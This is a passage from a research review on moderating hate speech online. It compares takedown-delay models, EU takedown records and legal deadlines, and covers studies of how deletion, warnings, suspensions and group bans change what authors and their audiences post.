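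The last row matters because the model predicts that posts will keep drawing reactions for a very long time. About three quarters of the reactions it predicts after the first day come after the third. Pfeffer and colleagues followed tweets for only three days, so their data can't confirm that later activity. Schneider and Rizoiu's model also has to infer from timing which tweets prompted which, so some late tweets that it attributes to an old post may be responses to something in the news.

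### A simulated network

*Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulates individual users instead. It extends SimSoM, a simulator built for *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) to study how fake accounts spread low-quality content.

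The main simulation has 10,006 accounts, linked as they were on Twitter, and each follows about 180 others. At each step, an active user either writes a new post or reposts one from their feed. Users are more likely to repost a post that is appealing, recent and already shared by several accounts they follow. In the original SimSoM, each feed keeps only the 15 newest posts. About 1% of new posts are illegal, and a tenth of the accounts write most of them.

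An illegal post survives each step with probability

p = e^(−1/τ)

where τ (tau) is the mean takedown delay. Truong and colleagues measure both delays and user activity in days, so one step appears to represent one day. With a mean delay of one day, 37% of illegal posts survive each step. With a mean delay of ten days, 90% do. When the platform removes a post, it disappears from every feed, including the feeds of people who received it as a repost.

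To find realistic delays, the researchers used the EU database of moderation decisions for 2024. They selected removals for which the platform cited illegality and compared each post's publication date with the date of the decision. The last column of the table comes from their fitted curves.

| Platform | Decisions citing illegality | Mean delay | Still up after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 93,358 | 6 days | 1% |
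| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 90% |

Truong and colleagues then ran the simulation with many delays and compared each with a network that removed nothing. They measured prevalence (here the illegal share of posts in users' feeds), impressions, and reach (the number of users who saw any illegal post). With a mean delay under nine hours, all three fell by about 95% or more. With a mean delay of one day, reach and impressions fell by only about 60%. As the delay grew, the reduction in prevalence shrank more slowly at first, but it was negligible once the mean delay reached 46 days.

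Removal still lowered prevalence at TikTok's and Facebook's delays, but had no significant effect at the longer delays of Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. These results hardly changed when the researchers made illegal posts rarer, concentrated them among fewer accounts or used an artificial network.

Late removal achieves so little because new posts push old ones out of the feed. The Twitter accounts that Truong and colleagues used to set activity levels posted about 0.24 times a day on average. Someone following 180 such accounts would get about 43 posts a day, enough to replace a 15-post feed almost three times. An illegal post that nobody reposts therefore soon drops out of the feed, even if the platform never removes it.

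The results for short delays are less reliable. If a step is a day, the platform removes 93% of illegal posts at each step when the mean delay is nine hours, and 63% when it is one day. These figures are close to the reported cuts of 95% and 60%, which suggests the simulation mostly reflects how many posts the platform removes in the first step. It provides little evidence on whether a platform should act after one hour or ten.

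### Testing the speed of spread

Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, compared a newer version of SimSoM with 819,952 Italian posts and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The simulation reproduced many patterns in the data, including how unevenly activity was spread among users. But the median delay before a post's first repost was 4.9 hours in the simulation and 0.1 hours (about six minutes) on Twitter.

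Verdolotti and colleagues attribute the lag to how the simulator schedules users, which prevents them from reacting to each other immediately. They changed the network and several other features, so the 4.9-hour figure may not apply to the simulation by Truong and colleagues. If that simulation has a similar lag, it greatly overstates how long a platform has to remove posts. Removing them after nine hours would then prevent much less than 95% of exposure on a real network.

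Schneider and Rizoiu's model may have the opposite problem. Its curve may be too steep at the start, which would make it underestimate how much a platform could gain by acting within the first hour. In the #climatescam example, a post has prompted 70% of its first day's reactions after 20 minutes. In the data collected by Pfeffer and colleagues, the median tweet had about 27% of its first day's views by then. However, views and reactions need not follow the same pattern, and tweets in a heated political discussion may attract faster reactions than most.

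Truong and colleagues also cite a 2022 model of viral misinformation by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in which removal within 30 minutes reduced prevalence by 93.8% and removal after four hours reduced it by 55.6%. The benefit declined within hours in that model, whereas a similar decline in the benefit, measured by reach and impressions, took about a day in the newer simulation. Faster removal works better in these models, but they don't provide a reliable deadline for platforms to act.

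### Why the two models seem to disagree

When posts were removed after one day, reach and impressions fell by about 60% in the simulation by Truong and colleagues, while harm fell by 29% and 13% in Schneider and Rizoiu's two discussions. Truong and colleagues still drew the more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they compared removal after a day with removal within hours, whereas Schneider and Rizoiu asked whether it achieves anything.

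The models also define delay differently, but this explains little of the gap. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that every harmful post stays up for exactly 24 hours, while a mean delay of one day includes many posts that are removed sooner. If the posts in the #climatescam example had random delays averaging one day, the harm reduction would rise only from 29% to 33%.

The assumed speed of spread matters more, and for very late removal it reverses which model shows the larger effect. Removing posts after 46 days has almost no effect in the simulation, but Schneider and Rizoiu's formula still gives a harm reduction of 14% for #climatescam. In their model, posts keep prompting reactions for months, while posts in the simulation have to compete with newer ones for a place in the feed.

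The models also treat copies differently. In Truong and colleagues' model, deleting a post also deletes all its reposts, as happens with plain reposts on X. Schneider and Rizoiu give each later post a new 24-hour delay, which better fits replies and separately written posts, since a platform has to find those one by one. Both models leave out screenshots and copies that the platform fails to recognise, so they probably overestimate what removal achieves.

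The estimates also cover different posts. The 29% figure is for a discussion in which posts prompted many others, while Truong and colleagues average over all illegal posts, including those that hardly anyone reposts. Schneider and Rizoiu measure harm by the number of harmful posts, so a reply with no readers adds as much harm in their model as a post with a million. Their percentages therefore can't be compared directly with cuts in reach or impressions.

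Truong and colleagues assume that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones. If illegal posts are more appealing, delay does more damage than in the simulation. The cascade studies described earlier conflict on whether this is true of hate speech. The assumption may also fit some kinds of illegal content better than others. Truong and colleagues note that scams may attract a broad audience, while posts related to human trafficking may be aimed at particular communities.

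Removing one post can also make room for another. Verdolotti and colleagues simulated a ban on the five accounts that did most to spread low-quality vaccine content. Deleting those accounts' later posts from a finished simulation lowered the low-quality share of content by 7.5 percentage points. Banning the same accounts while the simulation was running lowered it by only 5.9 points, because the remaining users reposted other low-quality content instead. The Facebook estimates of prevented dissemination do not account for this replacement.

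### What the takedown records leave out

The delays in the EU database come from a tiny and unusual share of moderation decisions, those that cite illegality. Facebook cited it in 8,613 of about 488 million decisions (0.002%), and YouTube in 0.4%. Platforms can usually remove an illegal post under their own rules instead, so Truong and colleagues think the database understates the amount of illegal content.

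This could make the measured delays too long. When software removes a post within seconds, it probably applies the platform's own rules, while cases recorded as illegal may more often begin with a complaint about a post the software missed. *Trading nuance for scale?*, another study of the database, found that automated decisions tended to be faster than manual ones. But the database leaves out illegal posts that platforms never remove, which makes the delays look too short. Truong and colleagues excluded X because its records looked suspicious.

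Averages across all illegal content are also a poor guide to how long hate speech stays up. For hate speech alone, the mean delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. On YouTube, the mean for other kinds of illegal content was as high as 2,362 days, which explains how the overall mean could reach 286 days. TikTok's means ranged from 1 to 54 days. Both hate speech delays are still far longer than one day, the delay at which the simulated cut in reach and impressions had already fallen to about 60%.

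The fitted curves add uncertainty because they match short delays better than long ones. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also fitted a curve that gave more weight to the slowest removals, which raised TikTok's estimated median delay from 4 days to 1,221.

### What a legal deadline can change

If removal works best within hours, a legal deadline could help. Germany's former law gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts, and Austria had a similar rule. The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline, as Truong and colleagues point out. It requires platforms only to decide in a "timely manner" and to act "expeditiously" against illegal content, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe it as setting a 24-hour limit.

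A post's total delay has two parts, the time before the platform learns of it and the time the platform then takes to decide. A deadline that starts with a notification shortens only the second part. In their 2024 transparency reports, most platforms give a median decision time of under 24 hours. In 2022 they reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours under the German and Austrian rules. These figures are self-reported, and the 2024 medians do not cover illegal content separately. But if they are roughly right, most of the delays of days or months in the EU database came before anyone notified the platform.

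Suppose a post gets half of its views in 80 minutes and follows the second curve from the earlier discussion of faster removal. If someone reports it after ten minutes, removing it 24 hours after the report prevents 5% of its views, and removing it one hour after the report prevents 53%. If the first report comes after nine days, removal prevents about 0.6% of views with either delay. A strict deadline therefore prevents many views only when people report a post almost immediately.

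Tight deadlines can also increase wrongful removals because reviewers have less time to read the conversation around a post, check what a coded word means or ask a lawyer. Fines can have the same effect. The platform in the earlier example should delete only posts that are at least 80% likely to be hateful. If the risk of fines made each miss count four times as much, that threshold would fall to 50%. In 2020, concerns about freedom of expression led France's Constitutional Council to strike down most of the Avia law, which would have given platforms 24 hours to remove hateful content.

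A platform can meet a short deadline by letting software decide, but users may not know this. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reports in *Rights without reach* (2025) that processing times on TikTok and X were so uniform that the platforms probably automated many decisions, without labelling them as the law requires. Uniform timing is only indirect evidence of automation. HateAid also found that illegal posts in coded language often stayed up, so a fast answer to a report does not guarantee a good decision.

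Truong and colleagues recommend that platforms immediately remove only obviously illegal posts. They suggest limiting the circulation of the others until a reviewer has decided. This would stop most further views without rushing the decision, although a lawful post would still lose some of its audience in the meantime. To shorten the time before notification, they suggest working more closely with trusted flaggers and prioritizing the most time-sensitive cases. Platforms could also use software to check posts at upload, but false alarms would again be a problem.

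## Whether removal changes what authors and bystanders post

Removing a post too late to protect its audience may still be worthwhile if the author or anyone else posts less hate afterwards. This effect is hard to test because people whose comments are deleted have usually just written something worse than their norm, and their next comment will probably be milder whatever the platform does. A simple comparison of their comments before and after the deletion would therefore overstate its effect.

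*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) separates the effect of having a comment deleted from the effect of merely breaking a rule. It studies ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit where volunteer moderators delete comments that break the rules. Moderators take a while to act, and some users keep commenting in the meantime, so the study compares what they write before the deletion with what they write afterwards. Deletion made users less likely to break the rules again immediately, but there was no evidence that it improved their behaviour in other ways.

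### Comments just above and below a threshold

That method needs a delay, so it doesn't work when software deletes a comment immediately. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used Facebook's thresholds instead. They studied 412 million public comments written in English by 1.3 million US adults between June and August 2022. Cheng worked for Meta at the time.

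The classifier in the study scores comments for violence and incitement, and Facebook enforces its hate speech rule separately. When a comment scores above a first threshold, Facebook hides it from readers unless they switch from the default view to one that shows all comments. Above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author. If the author had already broken the rules recently, Facebook also blocks them from posting for a day. Other users see no sign of the deleted comment.

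Suppose the deletion threshold is 0.90. A comment that scores 0.901 is hardly more violent than one that scores 0.899, and their authors should be similar, but Facebook deletes the first comment and only hides the second. If the first author then breaks fewer rules than the second, the deletion is the likely reason. This design, called regression discontinuity, comes close to a randomised trial for comments near the threshold.

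For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They gave more weight to comments closer to it, fitted a line to the results on each side and measured the jump between the two lines. They also had to allow for exceptions, because Facebook deletes some comments below the threshold after users report them and spares some above it. They therefore calculated

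effect of a deletion = jump in later violations / jump in the chance of deletion

Suppose Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 60% of those just above it. If authors just below the threshold commit 0.25 violations each in the next week, and authors just above it commit 0.20, the effect of a deletion is the change in violations divided by the change in the deletion rate, −0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations per deletion.

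The table shows the actual results. A violation here is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Whose later comments | Period | Change in violations per deletion | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author, first offence | 7 days | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Author, first offence | 28 days | −0.19 | −0.29 to −0.09 |
| Author, repeat offence | 7 days | −0.11 | −0.19 to −0.03 |
| Author, repeat offence | 28 days | −0.28 | −0.48 to −0.07 |
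| Everyone in a thread of up to 20 comments | Rest of the thread | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Everyone except the author in such a thread | Rest of the thread | −0.88 | −1.53 to −0.22 |
| Everyone in a longer thread | Rest of the thread | +2.27 | −3.02 to +7.56 |

These are large effects. Deletion roughly halved first-time offenders' violations in the following week, from an average of 0.23 among those just below the deletion threshold. In short threads, it prevented nearly one violation out of an average of 1.5. The result for longer threads is too uncertain to interpret, because its margin of error includes a fall as large as the one in short threads.

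Violations fell partly because people commented less. First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments in the first week, and deletion reduced that by 4.6. Violations per comment therefore fell by only about a quarter. After 28 days, commenting was no longer clearly lower, but violations were. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from taking part. That is plausible, though the 28-day estimate for commenting ranges from ten fewer comments to six more. The figures suggest that more than half of the four-week fall in first-time offenders' violations came in the first week.

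The effect on bystanders is harder to explain. They more likely posted less because the author left the argument after receiving a warning, which gave them less to respond to, than because the comment itself was gone. Comments just below the deletion threshold were already hidden from the default view, so few people would have read them either way. After a deletion, short threads had 13 fewer later comments counting the author's and seven fewer without them, so authors probably did post less.

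Hiding a comment had no significant effect on authors or threads. In the week after Facebook hid a first-time offender's comment, the author's violations changed by between −0.011 and +0.026, which rules out an effect similar to that of deletion. However, the threshold for hiding is lower than the threshold for deletion, so the hidden comments were milder, and hiding might work differently on worse ones. The study also compares hiding with leaving a comment up, but compares deletion with hiding, so it may understate the full effect of deletion.

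The biggest question is whether the results apply to hate speech. Someone who threatens a stranger in a heated argument may regret it the next day, but a warning probably won't stop a person from despising a minority. The study also relies on Facebook's own systems to count later violations, so an author who learned to make the same threat in coded language that those systems miss would appear to have improved.

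### Reporting 6,000 tweets

*The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) describes a Twitter experiment that came closer to testing hate speech. Outsiders can't delete other people's tweets at random, but they can report them at random, and reports make removal more likely. In July and August 2020, Jiménez-Durán collected 6,148 tweets, each by a different user. About 98% contained a slur about disability, mostly in phrases aimed at another person, and the rest contained a term used to deny the Holocaust. He randomly assigned half of the tweets to be reported the next day for hateful conduct.

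Twitter's rules covered both terms, but a majority of the crowdworkers labelling each tweet called it hate speech in only 30% of cases and offensive in 61%. Many people use this slur as a general insult, so the sample probably includes fewer committed haters than a sample of racist tweets would.

Within three weeks, Twitter removed 3.5% of the tweets in the reported group and 2.1% of the others. Reporting did not significantly change how many authors Twitter suspended, how much the authors used Twitter, or what share of their later tweets Perspective scored above 0.8 for toxicity. That share fell by less than 2%, which could easily be chance.

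The experiment provides almost no evidence about how authors react when Twitter removes a tweet, because reporting led to only 14 extra removals per 1,000 tweets. Even if every one of those 14 authors had stopped posting hateful tweets, the average for the whole group would have fallen by about 1.4%. The measured fall was slightly larger than that, but the experiment could not distinguish it from zero. The experiment does show that reporting a slur to Twitter in 2020 did little to change authors' behaviour on average.

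Twitter may also have punished some authors without outsiders seeing it, such as by locking their accounts for 12 hours to seven days. It told Jiménez-Durán that 270 of the 3,074 accounts in the reported group (8.8%) had broken its rules, and for many of these he found no visible penalty. If hidden penalties were common, the experiment is a somewhat better test of moderation than the 1.4 points suggest. But he could not count hidden penalties in the unreported group, so nobody knows how many his reports caused.

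Most of the tweets were replies, and the users they replied to did change their behaviour. These users spent 10% more time posting and liking if the tweet was in the reported group. Among users whom the tweet attacked, the increase was 13%, or about 13 minutes a week. Jiménez-Durán found no sign that the attackers left them alone afterwards. He thinks some of the people attacked had also reported the tweet and then heard from Twitter that it had acted.

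That could encourage someone to stay, but the effect is surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the 8.8% of cases in which Twitter confirmed a violation, the people attacked in those cases would have had to spend about two and a half times as long on Twitter as before. Either many more of the people attacked heard about a penalty, or chance exaggerated the result. He had planned the test for attacks in advance, which makes it less likely that the result is entirely due to chance, but the finding needs repeating.

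The 2020 removal rate mentioned earlier alongside the Twitter audit comes from the same paper, for which Jiménez-Durán had crowdworkers label about 10,000 random tweets from August 2020. A month later, 3.6% of the tweets that most annotators had called hateful were gone or came from suspended accounts, compared with 9.1% of those that all three had called hateful. These percentages are imprecise because the two groups contained only about 56 and 11 tweets, so they represent two tweets and one tweet. The true rate under the majority rule could be anywhere from under 1% to about 12%.

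### What people see before they write

Removal can also affect people who never had a post removed, because it changes the conversations they read. To test this, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, built an online forum and invited 180 people in Germany to it. Each participant commented on nine pictures about refugees, feminism, poverty, and gay and transgender rights. The researchers controlled which earlier comments each participant saw.

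One group saw two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments under each picture. A second group saw only the friendly and neutral comments, as if a moderator had deleted the hostile ones. A third saw only friendly comments, and a fourth saw hostile comments with replies objecting to them. Participants were not told that any comments were missing.

Raters who did not know which group a comment came from scored its hostility from 1 to 9. Deleting the hostile examples lowered the average score by 0.39 points, and leaving only friendly ones lowered it by 0.40. The replies lowered it by 0.14, which could be due to chance. Participants wrote 24 clearly hostile comments when they saw the full mix and four when the hostile examples were missing.

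In Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter's forum, what people saw others do seemed to matter more than what they saw others punished for. If that is right, quietly deleting hateful posts can improve a conversation more than leaving them up for others to condemn. But participants were paid, stayed for about ten minutes and could not get replies, and a rebuke may work better on people who expect to receive one themselves. The counts of hostile comments are also fragile because they depend on very few people. Eleven participants wrote the 24 hostile comments in one group, three wrote the four in another, and one person wrote seven of the 15 in the group that saw only friendly comments.

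A larger experiment, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), tested the idea on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In the summer of 2022, the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic text from about half of them for six weeks. It hid any text that a classifier scored above 0.3; a score of 0.3 roughly means that three in ten people would call the text toxic. The median delay on Twitter was 0.4 seconds, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap.

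The extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms served these users, and the average toxicity of what they saw fell by 73%. The toxicity of their own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, but did not change significantly on YouTube, which people mainly use to watch videos. The extension did not remove or alter anything the participants wrote, so neither fear of a penalty nor resentment at one can explain the change. Participants may have become less toxic partly because they saw fewer toxic posts to answer in kind.

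Grüning and Katsaros found no such effect on Nextdoor, where offensive posts were far rarer. The extension removed about one item in 15 from users' screens, which also helps explain why its results differ from Facebook's. Hiding one person's comment barely changes what anyone reads compared with hiding every toxic item in a reader's feed. A platform that removes only a small share of hate speech should therefore not expect a 25% improvement in what its users write.

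Participants with cleaner feeds spent 9% less time on Facebook and 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, mainly social media where the extension hid nothing. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic content worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and increased loneliness by more than twice as much. Hiding the same amount of other content at random had no such effect. The researchers suggest that many toxic posts come from people users know or agree with, and that losing those posts makes users feel less connected. Their threshold was again low, at 0.33, so the extension must have hidden a lot of swearing and political argument that no hate speech rule covers.

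### Notice, deterrence and resentment

On Facebook, deleting a comment changed its author's behaviour, but hiding it did not. Facebook sends a warning when it deletes a comment, and this may matter more than the text disappearing, because authors who don't know about a penalty can't learn from it or fear the next one.

Grüning and Katsaros describe an earlier randomised trial in which Twitter asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before they sent it. People sent fewer of these replies and also wrote fewer offensive tweets later. Twitter had removed nothing, so at least some authors seem to respond to a warning even without a penalty.

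The evidence for deterrence in the strict sense, fear of a worse penalty, is weaker. On Facebook, first-time offenders received only a warning, while repeat offenders were also blocked from posting for a day. Violations fell by about as much in both groups over the following week, with the day of the block excluded from the count. If fear were the main reason for the drop, we might expect the harsher penalty to have a larger effect, although repeat offenders may also be harder to deter.

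Fear of enforcement also depends on how likely users think it is. When Jiménez-Durán surveyed 3,027 American Twitter users in 2021, the median guess was that Twitter acted on 36% of hateful tweets, many times the rate he had measured. Users who overestimate the risk this much have little reason to become more cautious when a platform quietly removes a few more posts. Some might even learn where the real limits are when one of their own posts is removed.

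Removal could instead make authors angry and provoke them to post more. The Facebook study shows that this is not the usual reaction to deleted comments about violence, but an average can hide a minority who react badly. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences using 11.8 million messages from 2021 to 2025 that told Reddit users why moderators had removed something. They sorted users' later behaviour into three types. "Self-censorship" is an unusually steep drop in posting, "resistance" is an unusually high rate of further removals, and "compliance" is neither.

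Users complied more often after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator. They were most likely to stop posting after a message from an account shared by a forum's moderating team. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, and that a team account gives them no one to argue with.

The comparison is less favourable to bots than it looks, because bots and people handle different kinds of removals. More than half of the bots' messages concerned matters such as an account being too new to post. Only 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 7% of messages from team accounts. Bots still did better when the researchers compared removals for the same broad reason, but they probably handled the clearer cases within each category.

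Users who posted harmful or illegal content responded worst. Their average compliance score was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for people who had made formatting mistakes, and they were more likely both to stop posting and to break the rules again. Longer explanations were associated with more resistance, especially after harmful content, while positively worded ones were associated with less. These associations don't show that moderators should withhold their reasons, because moderators may write more to users who have behaved worse or have already started arguing. The study also has no comparison group of rule-breakers whose posts stayed up. Only about 1% of the messages concerned harmful or illegal content, a category much broader than hate speech.

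### Persuasion without removal

The celebrity campaign in Nigeria described at the start tried to change the same kind of behaviour without deleting anything. Jahani and colleagues measured an average fall of 2.5% in hate posts across all users assigned to see the videos, but X showed an advertisement to fewer than half of them. Among those who were shown one, they estimate a fall of 5.5%. About three quarters of the reduction lasted through the four months after the campaign ended, whereas the Facebook study followed authors for only four weeks.

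Deletion on Facebook had a far larger effect on each author, but it only affects authors whose posts a platform finds. Suppose deletion halves the hate an author posts later, and a platform deletes posts by one in 20 hateful authors. If all hateful authors post equally often, the total falls by 2.5%, the same as in the celebrity campaign. If the platform found four times as many authors, the total would fall by 10%. Detection therefore matters as much for changing behaviour as for limiting a post's audience.

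The videos reduced hate posts by 3.2% among users whose share of hateful posts was below the median, but the researchers found no significant effect on the more hateful half. The Reddit data show a similar pattern, with the worst violations being the hardest to correct. Facebook's repeat offenders are a partial exception, although two violent comments are not enough to establish that someone is a committed extremist.

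The most hateful users may still lose some of their audience. Jahani and colleagues also followed 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts the participants had often reposted. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience assigned to see the videos, participants reposted its hateful posts 2.9% less. People outside the experiment reposted them 2.1% less, though that result could be due to chance. The researchers calculate that this adds up to a fall of about half for the typical account, assuming the effect keeps building at the same rate with each percentage point. They think X's ranking system was partly responsible, because it shows a post to fewer people when fewer react to it.

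## Suspending users and banning groups

Removing a post affects only that post, often after most of its audience has seen it. Suspending an account also prevents its owner from posting more. Suppose a user writes ten hateful posts a month and each gets 500 views. Removing one of them after 400 views prevents 100 views, while suspending the user prevents 5,000 views of hateful posts a month for as long as the user stays away, along with all views of the user's harmless posts.

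A suspension also cuts an author off from their followers. Someone who returns under a new name has to rebuild that audience, while someone who loses only a post keeps it. Banning a group removes the place where its members found each other. But losing an account or a group gives people a stronger reason than losing one post to move to a site with fewer rules.

Platforms rarely suspend users for hate speech. In the audit by Tonneau and colleagues, Twitter had suspended fewer than one in ten of the people who posted hateful tweets. Most studies of suspension cover unusual cases, such as notorious forums, famous people and organised groups, and their results may not apply to an ordinary user with 200 followers.

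### Reddit's bans in 2015

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, which users create and run. In the summer of 2015 the company banned several of them under a new anti-harassment policy, including r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000 subscribers, and r/fatpeoplehate, where over 150,000 subscribers mocked overweight people. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied what members of the banned forums did next. They worked at three American universities, not for Reddit, and used a public archive of nearly 670 million posts and comments.

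The study followed 3,347 people who had posted at least five times in r/CoonTown and 22,211 who had done so in r/fatpeoplehate. The researchers matched each person with a user who had not posted in the banned forum but was active in other subreddits its members liked. The two users in each pair had similar account ages, numbers of posts and scores from other users' votes. If members changed more than their matches did, the ban was the likely reason.

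The researchers measured hate speech by counting certain terms. Software picked out the 100 terms most typical of each forum, and the researchers kept those that Reddit users mostly used in hate speech (23 for r/CoonTown and 18 for r/fatpeoplehate). Before the ban, r/CoonTown's members used about four more of these terms per 1,000 words than the users they were matched with. After the ban, the gap fell by 81%, to 0.8. The gap for r/fatpeoplehate fell by 91%.

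Members of the banned groups also left Reddit at higher rates than their matches. After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting, compared with 10% of their matches. Only slightly more of r/CoonTown's members stopped posting than their matches (19% and 16%), but 21% deleted their accounts, compared with 13% of their matches. Members who stayed did not clearly post less than their matches.

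The falls of 81% and 91% are less surprising than they look, because members had used most of these words in the forums that Reddit closed. The more useful finding is that members did not start using the words elsewhere on the site. Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified 275 subreddits where former r/CoonTown members at least doubled their activity, and 1,201 where former r/fatpeoplehate members did. Neither the newcomers nor the existing users wrote significantly more hate speech there because of the bans. Members also set up replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit banned these or they died out within weeks.

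A list of words can miss people who express the same hatred in new terms, and a group's slang may disappear with the group. When the researchers used all 100 typical terms instead of the 23, the fall for r/CoonTown was 59%. The result for r/fatpeoplehate is less relevant to hate speech as most platforms define it, because weight is not usually a protected characteristic.

Reddit made a much larger set of bans in 2020, which users called the Great Ban. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) reviews research that found top contributors often left, while casual users changed how they wrote. A small group reacted by posting highly toxic comments.

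### Three banned Twitter figures

The publicity from banning a famous person could make that person more popular. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, tested this on three men Twitter had banned: the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin. They collected over 49 million public tweets from the six months before and after each ban. The researchers worked at Rutgers University and Georgia Tech and had no affiliation with Twitter, and an Oversight Board research award partly funded the work.

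They counted tweets that mentioned each man, whether friendly or hostile. For each man, they also chose a similar account that Twitter had not banned, such as the Drudge Report for Jones, to check whether interest in such figures was falling anyway. They also tracked "supporters", people who had tweeted about one of the men at least ten times before the ban.

| | Jones | Yiannopoulos | Benjamin |
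|---|---|---|---|
| Followers at the time of the ban | 898,610 | 338,000 | 122,634 |
| Fall in tweets about him | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| Fall relative to the similar account | 64% | 81% | 79% |
| Supporters studied | 2,935 | 5,827 | 304 |
| Median fall in supporters' tweets | 9.3% | 10.0% | 18.5% |
| Median fall in supporters' toxicity scores | 1.2% | 12.5% | 3.8% |

The bans clearly did not make the three men more popular on Twitter. However, tweets about them had surged just before the bans, partly because opponents were calling for Twitter to act. Those critics lost interest once it did, so some of the later fall in tweets about the men does not reflect a loss of influence.

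The changes among supporters are smaller and less certain. The researchers selected people who had been very active before the ban but did not compare them with equally active followers of someone still on Twitter. Many such people would probably have tweeted less over the following months anyway. They also left out accounts that Twitter had banned by the time they collected the data, so they could have missed some of the supporters who reacted worst.

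Across the three bans that Jhaver and colleagues studied, 31% of supporters posted significantly more after the ban, while 43% posted significantly less. They write that the bans "fired up a small set of supporters" to post more, though 31% is not that small a share. Toxicity changed significantly for far fewer supporters, rising for 5% and falling for 8%.

The researchers also tracked 20 words and hashtags associated with the men. They estimate that the bans reduced the use of 13 and increased the use of seven, though one of the reductions was too small to distinguish from chance. But these estimates compare each term's use with what its earlier trend predicted, so a term can fall in use and still count as a rise. Use of the hashtag #qanon8chan fell from 159 tweets a day to 58, which counts as a 90% rise because the earlier trend predicted a steeper fall. The results are therefore weak evidence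 about whether banning a person also stops their ideas from spreading.

Studies of other removals suggest similar effects. Grüning and Katsaros cite a 2023 study by Müller and Schwarz in which the followers of a major political account became less toxic and less active after its removal. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* describes research on more than 500,000 Twitter users. The research found that Twitter's mass suspensions in January 2021 reduced misinformation, but it did not measure hate speech.

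### Removing the leaders of hate organisations

Thomas and Wahedi worked for Meta, so in *Disrupting hate* (2023) they could use the company's internal records to measure what people read after a ban as well as what they wrote. They studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Facebook did this to leave nobody on the platform who could help the others regroup.

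The study covered the organisations' audiences, not the people Facebook removed. Someone belonged to an audience if, in the month before the removal, they had viewed more than four of the core members' posts or interacted with those members directly. Thomas and Wahedi took a 10% sample, which came to 26,359 people. Facebook acted whenever its investigators had gathered enough evidence, so the six removals came at different times. This let the researchers compare people whose organisation had just lost its leaders with people whose organisation still had them.

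Before the removals, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day, as judged by Facebook's classifier. Afterwards they saw nearly half an item less a day, a fall of about 10%. They also saw less hate from people whom Facebook had not removed, so the loss of the removed users' posts does not explain the whole reduction. They wrote slightly less hateful content too, but it made up the same share of their posts because they posted less overall.

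At first, the quarter of the audience who had viewed the most posts from the organisation viewed and wrote more hate. To see whether this lasted, the researchers extended the data from 44 to 73 days and added comparison groups of Facebook users with similar interests. Over the longer period, hate fell even among this most engaged quarter. The early increase is less certain than the average result, because it disappeared under one of the alternative statistical methods.

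This is the strongest study of how a ban affects an audience, since it measures views and has a credible comparison group. But it covers only six removals and cannot show what happened a year later. Both authors worked for Meta, whose policy they were evaluating, and the company did not share the individual-level data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

Thomas and Wahedi also argue that most of the audience did not follow the organisations to other sites. If the most engaged users had done so, the researchers would have expected an immediate drop in activity on Facebook, not a rise. This evidence is only indirect, because people can complain on Facebook and join a Telegram channel on the same day, and Facebook's records would show only the complaint.

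### Warning a suspended user's followers

A suspension might deter other users if they notice it. In *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues at New York University tested this with about 4,300 Twitter users who had used hateful language and followed an account that Twitter had suspended. They sent most of these users, chosen at random, a public tweet warning that someone they followed had been suspended for hateful language and that they could be too. The rest received no warning.

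A single warning reduced the share of recipients' tweets with hateful language by up to about 10% over the following week. Warnings written to seem legitimate and respectful worked best, with possible reductions of 15% to 20%. The warnings came from small accounts with no power to suspend anyone, so a message from Twitter might have had more effect. Deleting a comment and warning its author had a larger effect on Facebook, but those comments were violent, and the deletion added a penalty to the warning.

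People in both the treatment and control groups followed suspended accounts, so the experiment does not measure the effect of suspension alone. It shows that telling followers about a suspension has an additional effect. A platform could do this cheaply, but it would have to reveal why it had banned a particular person.

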